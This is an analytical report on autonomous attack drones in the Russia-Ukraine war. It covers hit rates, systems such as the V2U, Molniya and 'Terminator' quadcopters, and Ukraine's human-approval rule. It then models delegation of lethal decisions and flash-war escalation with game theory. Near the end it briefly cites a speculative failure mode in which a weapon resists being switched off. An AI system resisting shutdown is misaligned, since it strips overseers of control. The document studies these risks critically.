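A CSIS paper covering the war up to about the end of 2024 puts the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, where autonomous navigation includes guidance over the last stretch of the flight. In 2024 a Ukrainian official gave figures of 10 to 50 percent for drones flown by hand and about 80 percent for assisted ones. Both sets of figures are out of date, because jammers and drones have changed since. DroneXL (2026) gives a newer hit rate of over 70 percent for autonomous attacks by drones from a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its article summarises a New York Times investigation by C.J. Chivers, based on 18 months of reporting.

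If every flight has the same chance of success, the average number of flights needed for one hit is one divided by that chance, which gives 6.7 flights at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. This agrees fairly well with CSIS's statement that one or two assisted drones can achieve what used to take eight or nine. A commander who wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit needs 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one.

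By the same arithmetic, a unit using terminal guidance needs only a fifth as many flights for the same number of hits, which helps an army short of pilots. Training is also quicker. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

The high rates call for some caution. CSIS drew on interviews with officers and manufacturers, and noted that Ukrainian forces were content with a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras had been testing machine vision for almost two years and called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but that units struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The gap may exist because the higher rates describe only drones that locked on, while his complaint includes those lost on the way.

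The improvement in hit rate is believable, because the mechanism is simple and several sources describe it. But hit rate does not measure reaction time, and CSIS says the rate rises because the drone no longer depends on an unbroken link or the pilot's skill.

### Drones that attack what a person has chosen

Schmidt's company Swift Beat makes the Bumblebee, a drone that can continue attacking a target it has locked on to even if it loses all contact with its operator, according to Charter97's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the Chivers investigation. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) likewise describes a drone that someone points at a target. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebees could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, LB.ua reports. Being able to fly without a pilot does not mean a drone can choose its own target,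 and a Bumblebee that finishes an attack on a target its operator picked is semi-autonomous.

Swift Beat also makes the Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines behind the front. Its software does more of the searching. According to UNITED24 Media, it highlights objects in the video and the drone attacks one once the operator approves it. The operator stays in contact with the drone through the Starlink satellite network. An unnamed source told the German newspaper BILD that the Hornet may have a range of 100 km, carries about five kilograms of explosive and costs less than €5,000.

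Both drones leave time for a human decision, but the state of the link seems to determine when the person's role ends. The Hornet's operator has a satellite connection and can approve the target after the software has found it, while the Bumblebee's operator may lose contact and so has to choose the target before that happens.

Russia reached this stage slightly earlier than Ukraine. In mid to late 2023 it began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target. Ukraine demonstrated comparable drones in March 2024. The Lancet's software had faults. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The following month, Western experts questioned whether the drone could recognise objects reliably.

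In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot. It appears to navigate with stored maps and image recognition. Its developers say that operators determine the target and the drone carries out the strike by itself, which makes it Russia's nearest counterpart to the Bumblebee.

Ukrainian officials have claimed greater autonomy for a "mothership" drone that carries two FPVs up to 300 km. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said in May 2025 that it could find, identify and strike targets autonomously, including aircraft and air defences. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the system was, because it was still being tested on the battlefield.

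### Russian drones without an antenna

The Institute for the Study of War also described a Russian drone that does not need a person to authorise the final strike. A Ukrainian radio warfare expert observed six of them operating as a swarm on 18 May 2025, with their wings painted in different colours so that the drones could recognise each other. Each carries a 3 kg warhead up to 80 km, navigates visually using the terrain, and detects, classifies and selects targets itself. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

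The drone was probably the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an AI-equipped attack drone. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robotics, and navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation was so effective. The article also reports that air defence units in the Sumy region intercepted an MS001, another Russian drone with a Jetson Orin.

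The same approach later appeared on the Molniya, a much cheaper drone. Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described one with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he said he had previously seen this only on the V2U, which he believes Russia uses to train its software. Beskrestnov has also reported a modified Shahed, the Geran Seeker, that recognises targets and homes in on them automatically.

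On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian specialists believe the drone was fully autonomous. It was flying with about five others, and none was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on the module was not encrypted, and the specialists say they found pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

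The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone when it struck. The computer alone would be much weaker evidence, because resellers offer the same module for a few hundred dollars. Claims about what the software was meant to recognise depend on the Ukrainian reading of the code. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

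The drone's operators also made part of the decision by sending it to that particular petrol station. The software was supposed to pick out an object there, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone never reached one, because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

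The Molniya was an autonomous weapon if its target was the tank, because the software selected the tank. If its target was the station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit. Either reading is defensible under a definition that depends on the word "selects". The drone did not need to react quickly in either case, since neither the station nor its tanks could move.

### The test in "Terminator mode"

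Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, has described a weapon with far fewer limits. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that his company's drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction about two years earlier. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

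By his account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to a setting called Terminator mode. They then searched a defined area and attacked whatever their software found there. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the company has not repeated the trial, and that there was no video feed or other link to the drones. Without a link, no person could approve or stop an attack once the drones had left.

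Because there was no link, no one on the launching side, including Kokhanovskyy, could watch the attack through the drones, and no video of it has appeared. Ukrainian crews later sent ordinary piloted drones to inspect the area. 24 Kanal quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that they found a couple of soldiers and one truck.

An inspection like that can show that people died, but not what killed them. To attribute the losses to the quadcopters, someone would have to know that the soldiers were alive and the truck intact before the launch, and that nothing else struck the area before the inspection. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or piloted drones could have done the same damage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an article by the researcher Gerald Mako, notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't.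 The many reports of the test in June 2026 all rely on a single interview with one man.

Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the matter. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and thinks Ukraine should change the rule that keeps a person in the final step.

The basic claim is still plausible. The technology for a drone that attacks anything its software recognises was available in 2024, and Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that a crude version was feasible. It is reasonable to believe that someone launched ten quadcopters in this mode, but less certain that they killed anyone. It is unknown how well they could tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a civilian. In a report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Ars Technica raised the danger of friendly fire and doubted that anyone could say how the quadcopters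 compared with human pilots.

### How common these weapons are

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning "at scale". The figures available at the time support this. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. Russia's 30 to 50 swarm drones a day were also few compared with the more than 5,000 drones a day that Ukraine alone was building.

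By late 2026, the 2025 finding was out of date, at least on terminal guidance. Meduza reported in August that armies had used machine vision at scale, though only in the final stage of an attack and on a target that an operator had already chosen. Newser's summary from January describes both armies fielding drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack without operator control.

Evidence that software commonly selects the target is much weaker. The Ukrainian outlet DSnews.ua reported that on 3 July 2026, three days before the deaths at the petrol station, Beskrestnov said Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. But he has also said that autonomous target selection is in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Both statements could be true if Russia is running a large test in one region, and Ukrainian officials say it has been testing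 these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

| Drone | Who chooses the target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 and Tyuvik (Russia) | Operator | Combat footage; developers' statements |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Operator, before any loss of contact | New York Times investigation; soldiers' accounts |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Operator, from objects the software highlights | Press reports, partly from an unnamed source |
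| Molniya with AI (Russia) | Operator chooses the site, software the object | Wreckage and code that Ukraine examined |
| V2U (Russia) | Software | Wreckage that Ukraine examined |
| "Terminator" quadcopters (Ukraine) | Software, within an area | One manufacturer's account |

### Ukraine's rule on human approval

Ukraine's rules in effect forbid letting AI make the final decision to hit a target, according to 24 Kanal. Mako describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly, so the rule must cover the decision to strike but not the steering. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, so the people applying the rule partly decide what it forbids.

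Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment, told reporters that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets with no operator involved. Soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026) in October that the decision to attack remained with people, a rule that also covers interceptors.

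Human approval is a weaker safeguard when jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator. CSIS says that operators can override the drone's autonomous functions, but they can't do so once they lose contact. At an illustrative speed of 25 metres per second, an FPV needs 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, a civilian could walk up to the truck, or the software could drift to another object as the Lancet's did, and nobody could call off the attack. The operator would still have complied with the rule, because a person chose the target.

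One manufacturer is not the only source of pressure to relax the rule. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. The tests comply with the rule only if a person still confirms each strike or the government treats trials as an exception, as it may have done with the quadcopters in 2024. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone-autonomy company, told LB.ua in October that it was already impossible to stop the development.

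### What drove each step

The Institute for the Study of War expected AI in drones to bring faster decisions, resistance to jamming, less need for operators, and fewer human errors in identifying targets. The two armies' response to their disappointing early machine vision shows which problem was most urgent.

Both sides turned to fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin cable as they fly. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian units used these drones from mid-2024 to hit armoured vehicles with precision, and by May 2025 a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was also concentrating on them. The cable does not shorten the pilot's reaction time, and he stays in control until impact, so it would have been of little use to armies racing to remove slow human decisions. As a way to beat jamming, however, it was cheaper and more reliable than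 immature software.

Jamming explains terminal guidance most clearly. The Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine developed machine vision in response to Russian electronic warfare, because drones were losing their signal before they reached the target. Jamming of satellite navigation also gave Russia a reason to make the V2U navigate by camera. Once a drone can fly to an area without an outside signal, letting it choose a target there is a smaller technical step, and may be the only way to complete an attack if the link stays down.

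The shortage of people is the other strong cause. Ukrainian officers and officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat because Russia has far more troops, and CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" for Ukraine. Software that lets a beginner hit a target after a day's training eases the shortage, and a drone that needs no pilot would ease it further. However, the evidence that the shortage motivated the V2U or the Terminator test is circumstantial.

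A drone that sends no radio signals can also evade the detectors that many soldiers and civilians near the front carry to warn them of drones transmitting nearby. After finding the Molniya without an antenna, Beskrestnov warned that a drone detector "no longer saves you".

These reports give little support to the argument that drones need autonomy because human pilots are too slow. Mako predicts that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. But the test he discusses involved soldiers and a truck, and nobody has said that a human pilot would have been too slow to hit them. Fedorov gave faster response as a reason for autonomy, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, but he was talking about interceptors facing mass air attacks.

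An army's reason for automating an attack does not limit how the weapon behaves afterwards. The pilot of an FPV with terminal guidance can still break off the attack unless something interferes with the signal, but nobody can call off a Molniya built without an antenna after launch, even when there is no jamming.

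## Why rivals might hand over the decision to attack: the theory of delegation

Neither the interceptions over Ukraine nor the attacks on the ground show an army giving up the decision to attack because its people were too slow. The argument that armies will delegate this decision anyway is that each side, even if it prefers to keep people in charge, may do so for fear that its rival will delegate first. Game theory can show what preferences the two armies would need to have for this fear to lead them to delegate.

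### What an army gains by removing the operator

Altmann and Sauer expect that a weapon that does not have to wait for its operator will have "a clear tactical advantage" over a slower, remotely controlled enemy. Their main example is air combat, where an uncrewed jet could make turns that no human pilot would endure and open fire without waiting for permission. Only opening fire without permission requires delegation, since a remotely controlled jet can turn just as hard.

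The American political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the same problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the research institute GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he focused on how autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over choices in battle. An army gains some of that speed by giving up some control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz describes the attraction as the chance to act before an opponent has finished deciding.

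As reaction times shrink, a person in or on the loop may become a liability. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, illustrates this with Phalanx, the gun that US Navy ships carry as a last-ditch defence. When a missile is seconds away, the crew has no time for discussion, even if a person on the enemy side chose the target. Phalanx therefore shows why a navy delegates in response to fast weapons, rather than in response to the enemy's own delegation. One side's removal of its operators gives the other a reason to do the same only if it makes the first side faster in a way that makes waiting more dangerous for the second.

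### Robert Work's remark

On 30 March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told David Ignatius of the Washington Post that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate. He said that how to compete with such a rival was "not something that we have fully figured out".

Altmann and Sauer also cite a Defense News report from the same day as evidence that Work thought the delegation of lethal authority was inevitable. The words they quote from the conversation are more guarded, describing a country that would rather not delegate but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

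According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how AI developers can make claims that others can check, several great powers have opposed a ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that "if we don't develop them, others will". This is a reason to develop the weapons, which is a smaller step than using them without approval, because an army can own the software and leave it switched off.

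### Three versions of the choice

Suppose two armies each choose between restraint, where a person approves every attack, and delegation, where weapons may attack without that approval. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Each outcome has a number for how much an army likes it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such preferences, and their order matters more than their size.

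| Outcome for one army | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken (accident cost of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It delegates alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an army that delegates alone gets 4 because it is faster than its enemy, which gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both delegate, each gets 2. An army therefore gains one point by delegating whatever its enemy does, which makes delegation a dominant strategy. Both armies delegate, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

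In this game, an army would delegate even if it were certain that the enemy would hold back. Mistrust therefore plays no part, though people often blame such a race on it. Even a sincere promise from the enemy would not change the army's choice unless the payoffs also changed.

Now suppose that the armies value mutual restraint at 4 and delegating alone at 3, perhaps because they would rather keep control of their own weapons than gain a lead in speed. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Delegation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

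This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are both stable, because neither army gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome depends on how much the armies mistrust each other, because two armies that both prefer restraint will still delegate if each thinks the other probably will.

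The third version returns to the prisoner's dilemma and adds the danger that two automated forces set each other off, starting a fight neither side wanted. Such accidents lower only the payoff for mutual delegation. Delegation still dominates if they lower it by less than 1. If the reduction is larger, mutual delegation is worth less than restraining alone, so an army that expects the enemy to delegate does better to hold back.

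Game theorists call this chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If neither army randomises its choice, then in each stable outcome one delegates and the other accepts being slower.

In this game, the more confident an army is that the enemy will hold back, the more it is tempted to delegate, whereas in the stag hunt trust has the opposite effect. With an accident penalty of 2, restraint brings 1 + 2*p* and delegation brings 4*p*, so delegation is better when *p* is above one half. An army may also want to delegate early and let the enemy know, so that the enemy has to give way. If both armies try this, they end up with the worst outcome in the game.

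Work's remark fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which his government would delegate regardless of what its competitor did. But the remark is weak evidence of American preferences, because a government that planned to delegate anyway would have good reason to say the same thing.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a scenario that presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on the weapons and rapid deployment. Her worst result is to accept limits while the rival secretly speeds up, and her best is the reverse. A language model wrote the scenario to fit a payoff order the researchers had specified, so it does not show that real ministers rank the outcomes this way.

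The same project shows how hard it is to tell which game a situation resembles. The researchers had a model match AI risks to six standard games. It found 604 risks that involved several parties making strategic choices, and on average each plausibly fitted three of the games.

### What would change the game

The more it matters who shoots first, the worse it is for one side to hold back alone. In their earlier essay *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*, Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which one swarm could wipe out the other within seconds, so an army that hesitated could lose its whole swarm.

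Suppose this lowers the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to −2. In the stag hunt, an army would then hold back only if it were more than 80 percent sure that the enemy would too, up from 50 percent. In the third game, fear of an accident would make an army hold back only if the loss from an accident exceeded 4, up from 1. Over Ukraine, each engagement matters much less. A slow interceptor crew may let a Shahed through, but the crew can still fight the next one.

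Verification, meaning a reliable way to check what the other side is doing, reduces the reward for cheating. Suppose the armies in the prisoner's dilemma agree not to delegate for a year, and one of them secretly delegates from the start. It gets 4 points a month until the enemy finds out and delegates too, then 2 points a month. If the enemy takes three months to find out, the cheating army gets 30 points over the year, compared with 36 for keeping the agreement. Cheating earns more points only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Fast detection therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which an army has no reason to delegate if it expects the enemy to keep the agreement.

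Fast detection may not be possible. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. An army could pass an inspection and change the setting back within minutes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* mentions possible checks at a bottleneck in manufacturing such weapons, but leaves open how feasible they would be.

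In wartime, an army can also examine wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with Russia's Molniya drones. A drone with the same software and an antenna would have been harder to classify. The specialists were also lucky that the code was unencrypted, and Russia can easily encrypt it next time.

The advantage of going first also ends sooner if the enemy can copy quickly. Altmann and Sauer stress that rivals can copy or steal software, and doubt that any country would keep its lead for long. They expect this to feed an arms race, since any country that already builds armed drones could follow the first to delegate. But a shorter lead also lowers the reward for going first. Russia took four months to copy Ukraine's first interceptors. In the example above, a lead of that length yields 32 points over the year, still less than the 36 from mutual restraint. However, an army that might lose the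 war this month may not care about the rest of the year.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate their importance to avoid investing too little. Rivals may then respond to each other's spending.

Altmann and Sauer raised a similar worry when they asked in *Speed kills!* who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. At the time, Altmann and Sauer could reply that no country needed autonomous weapons to match a rival, because nobody had any. The Russian wreckage has weakened that reply, at least for Ukraine.

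More reliable weapons could lead both armies to delegate when fear of an accident would otherwise have held one of them back. If engineers cut the accident cost in the game of chicken from 2 to 0.5, mutual delegation is worth 1.5 to each army, which is more than it would get by restraining alone. Delegating is then once again the better choice whatever the other army does.

Armies decide whether to delegate based on how reliable they believe the weapons are, and they may be wrong. Horowitz describes how a new technology often goes through a period of hype, when users overestimate how well it works, and later a "trust gap", when they underestimate it. During the hype, two armies might underestimate the expected harm from accidents and delegate as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, then discover that they were in a game of chicken.

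### Why commanders may hold back anyway

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that an army would want to delegate if its enemy did not, but commanders have reasons not to. Horowitz observes that militaries want their systems to work, and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not. Militaries also want full control over their weapons, and political leaders prefer to keep their options open when a conflict might escalate. Doubts about whether anyone can fully test AI systems have been a major obstacle to the American military adopting them.

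Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear forces, where a single mistake could be catastrophic. His argument is weaker for a small attack drone that costs a few thousand euros, because a commander can accept losing some to faulty software. He would be much less willing to accept software that might hit his own soldiers. Altmann and Sauer, who expect a race for speed, accept that this danger gives militaries a reason to avoid full autonomy. Machines could kill their own side faster than anyone could intervene, so a person in the chain acts as a fail-safe.

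The danger is hard to remove by testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI as brittle, meaning its performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from its training, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a model trained and tested only in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert, and the army using it would not learn of the problem until combat.

Friendly fire can happen whether or not the enemy delegates, so it lowers both payoffs for delegating. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegation was better by only one point. If friendly fire takes away 1.5 points, delegating alone is worth 2.5, against 3 for mutual restraint, and mutual delegation is worth 0.5, against 1 for restraining alone. Restraint is then better whatever the enemy does, so the army keeps people in charge. If delegation gave a larger advantage in speed, the army would have to fear friendly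 fire more for restraint to remain the better choice.

How strong that fear is depends on where the weapon operates. Ukraine sends helicopters and jets after Shahed drones, so an interceptor that chose its own targets could hit a friendly aircraft. If commanders can confine a weapon to an area without their own troops, most of this reason for restraint disappears, although civilians may still be there.

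Desperation also affects how willing states are to delegate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected cautious government bureaucracies to be slow to adopt AI for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations. They thought states that feared losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the most willing to tolerate risky automation. An army short of soldiers, such as Ukraine's, may reason similarly about conventional weapons.

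Treating each country as a single player hides disagreements inside it. Horowitz imagines that militaries reluctant to adopt unproven technology could clash with governments that want to hurry because they expect wars to be fought at machine speed. Similarly, at least one drone manufacturer opposes Ukraine's rule on human approval, while commanders support it.

Armies also have more than two options. They can leave the choice of target to a person and automate the rest of the attack, as MaXon does. Horowitz makes the related point that software that detects missile attacks faster could give leaders more time to think. Removing a person who approves targets before launch saves so little time that the payoff from delegating alone might be 3.1 instead of 4. Mutual restraint is worth 3, and even a slight fear of friendly fire would outweigh the 0.1 advantage.

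Jamming can rule out this compromise for targets that a drone finds after launch. The resulting pressure to delegate comes from the enemy's jammers and would be just as strong if the enemy kept a person in charge of every weapon it fired, so a promise by both sides to keep people in control would not relieve it.

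## How fast automated fighting could widen a war: the theory of escalation

Two armies might let their weapons attack without approval because of jamming, a shortage of operators or fear of being slower. Even then, the argument from speed holds only if those weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene and the fighting spreads. It could spread in four ways. An error could set off a chain of automatic replies. A government might strike first because it expects the opening exchange to decide the outcome. Leaders might misread an attack because they have too little time to think. Or a country might lose conventional forces so quickly that it fears for its nuclear weapons. Of these, only the chain of automatic replies could continue without a human decision.

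### An error that triggers automatic replies

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he has warned of a "flash war" since at least 2018. In Foreign Policy (2018), he noted that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but armies have no equivalent. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in such a war, thousands of drones on each side might react to each other along a whole front. People would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time.

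The escalation starts with a mistake, such as a weapon firing at something it has misidentified. Enemy weapons nearby detect the shot and fire back without waiting for approval. The first side's weapons now face real fire, so the fight will grow even if the software on both sides works as intended from then on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-guided weapons.

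An automated exchange of fire requires both armies to have weapons that may fire back without human approval and are close enough to detect and reach each other. Nobody can stop both sides at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that states, unlike traders on a stock exchange, have no authority above them that enforces the same rules on everyone. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has nonetheless suggested circuit breakers for military AI. An army could, for instance, set its own weapons to stop returning fire automatically after ten engagements until a person restarts the function. But if the enemy had no such rule, the army that paused would lose weapons while it waited.

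People can slow such a chain because they understand vague orders. Scharre gives the example of an order to defend yourself but not start a war, which a soldier can follow by judging the situation. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. He also expects fighting on this scale to be several decades away.

### How many errors to expect

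An error can be very unlikely in any one engagement but almost certain over a month. Suppose that automated weapons attack the wrong target once in every 10,000 engagements and fight 33,000 engagements in a month, the number of drones that Ukraine credited to its interceptors in March 2026. They would make an average of 3.3 errors a month, and the chance of making none would be about 4 percent (0.9999^33,000).

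An army fighting on that scale would therefore have to plan for errors even if its weapons were very reliable. The error rate is hypothetical, and people still control most interceptions over Ukraine, so the calculation is not an estimate of what happens there.

The calculation also assumes, probably wrongly, that the error rate stays constant and that errors are independent. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that recognition software loses accuracy if nobody retrains it when conditions change, for example when soldiers start wearing different uniforms. Drones with the same software would also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. An army might go a month without an error, and then a new kind of decoy might fool a hundred of its drones in an hour.

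Colijn and Podar also list more speculative failures, such as a weapon that resists being switched off. An ordinary misidentification could start a flash war without any of these.

### When one error becomes many

Whether an error stays small depends on *r*, the average number of further automatic engagements that each engagement sets off. If *r* is 0.5, an error leads on average to half a further engagement, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the error itself, approaches two. Whenever *r* is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − *r*), so even an *r* of 0.9 produces only ten engagements. Faster weapons would get through those ten sooner but would not add to them.

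When *r* is above 1, each round has more engagements than the last. Suppose that *r* is 1.5, each round of replies takes 10 seconds and people need 120 seconds to intervene. There would be time for 12 rounds, and the twelfth would have about 130 engagements (1.5 to the power of 12). If each round took 5 seconds, there would be time for 24 rounds, and the last would have about 17,000 engagements, unless the two sides ran out of weapons first.

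The table gives the average number of engagements within those 120 seconds, counting the original error.

| *r* | 60-second rounds | 10-second rounds | If nobody ever intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 387 | Grows until weapons run out |
| 2 | 7 | 8,191 | Grows until weapons run out |

Speed is therefore dangerous only when each round of fighting brings more replies than the last. The danger then depends on how many rounds occur before people can intervene, so halving the time they need helps as much as doubling the length of each round.

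An army can also influence *r* directly. Suppose ten enemy weapons are close enough to detect each engagement, and each has a 15 percent chance of firing in response. Then *r* is 1.5. If both armies allow only half of their weapons to return fire automatically, *r* falls to 0.75 and an error leads to four engagements on average.

Even if all ten weapons could respond, about 37 percent of chains would end by chance, mostly because no weapon reacted to the original error. But with 3.3 errors a month, there would be about an 87 percent chance each month that at least one chain kept growing.

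Ordinary interceptions over Ukraine have an *r* close to zero. When an interceptor destroys one Shahed, the others keep flying towards their targets, and the interceptor is usually destroyed too. Replies could multiply only if both sides had groups of armed drones that return fire, like the swarms Altmann and Sauer imagine.

The best objection to the idea of a flash war is that weapons take time to reach their targets. An interceptor flying at 310 km/h covers about 860 metres in 10 seconds and 10 km in two minutes. Two swarms close together could destroy each other in that time, but they could not spread the fighting to another region. At that speed, an interceptor would need more than six minutes to fly the P1-Sun's full range of 34 km, so a person who could intervene within two minutes would have time to recall it if its link still worked.

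Jamming and cyber attacks are exceptions, because their signals arrive almost at once. With drones, a flash war is more likely to end as a very fast local battle. It would widen only if leaders responded to their losses by attacking other targets.

### Pressure to strike first

A government might also start a war deliberately because it expects to lose its weapons if the other side attacks first. As in the stag hunt over whether to delegate, two governments that both prefer peace may still fight if each thinks the other is about to attack.

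Suppose that peace is worth 10 to a government, a war it starts is worth 6 and a war the enemy starts is worth 2. If the chance of an enemy attack is *q*, waiting is worth 10 − 8*q* on average, so striking first is better once *q* is above 50 percent. If the first strike is more decisive, so that the two wars are worth 8 and 0, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If it hardly matters who shoots first, and the wars are worth 4.5 and 3.5, the threshold rises to about 85 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show how a government that wants peace could attack on a fairly weak suspicion.

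The advantage of going first creates this pressure. Faster weapons increase that advantage if they let the attacker destroy the enemy's force before it reacts, but reduce it if they let the defender respond in time, because a surprise attack then gains little. An army might therefore discourage a first strike by setting its weapons to return fire instantly, but that setting also raises *r*, and with it the danger that an error starts a chain of replies.

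Writing about automation in general, Horowitz and colleagues argue that faster reactions may strengthen deterrence and give leaders more time when one country has them, but may do harm when both react at machine speed. They connect this to what the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling called the "premium on haste".

This pressure matters only if the opening exchange is decisive, or at least looks decisive. That seems unlikely in a war like the one in Ukraine, where one manufacturer says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month and an army can replace a lost swarm. It is more plausible in a short war at sea, where one side might lose ships that take years to replace.

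History also gives some reason for doubt. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Leaders who fear an attack usually have other options, such as dispersing their forces so that no single strike can destroy them.

### Less time to read intentions

A government that loses a radar to a drone has to work out whether the attack was deliberate, who ordered it and what might follow. It can examine the wreckage, question its own commanders and telephone the other side if it has six hours to respond, but with only six minutes it has to guess, and it could treat an accident as the start of an invasion.

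Leaders would have less information, and Horowitz describes a psychological effect that makes this worse. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished quick, intuitive judgements from slower, more deliberate ones. People under time pressure rely more on the quick kind, so leaders would also think less carefully about the information they had.

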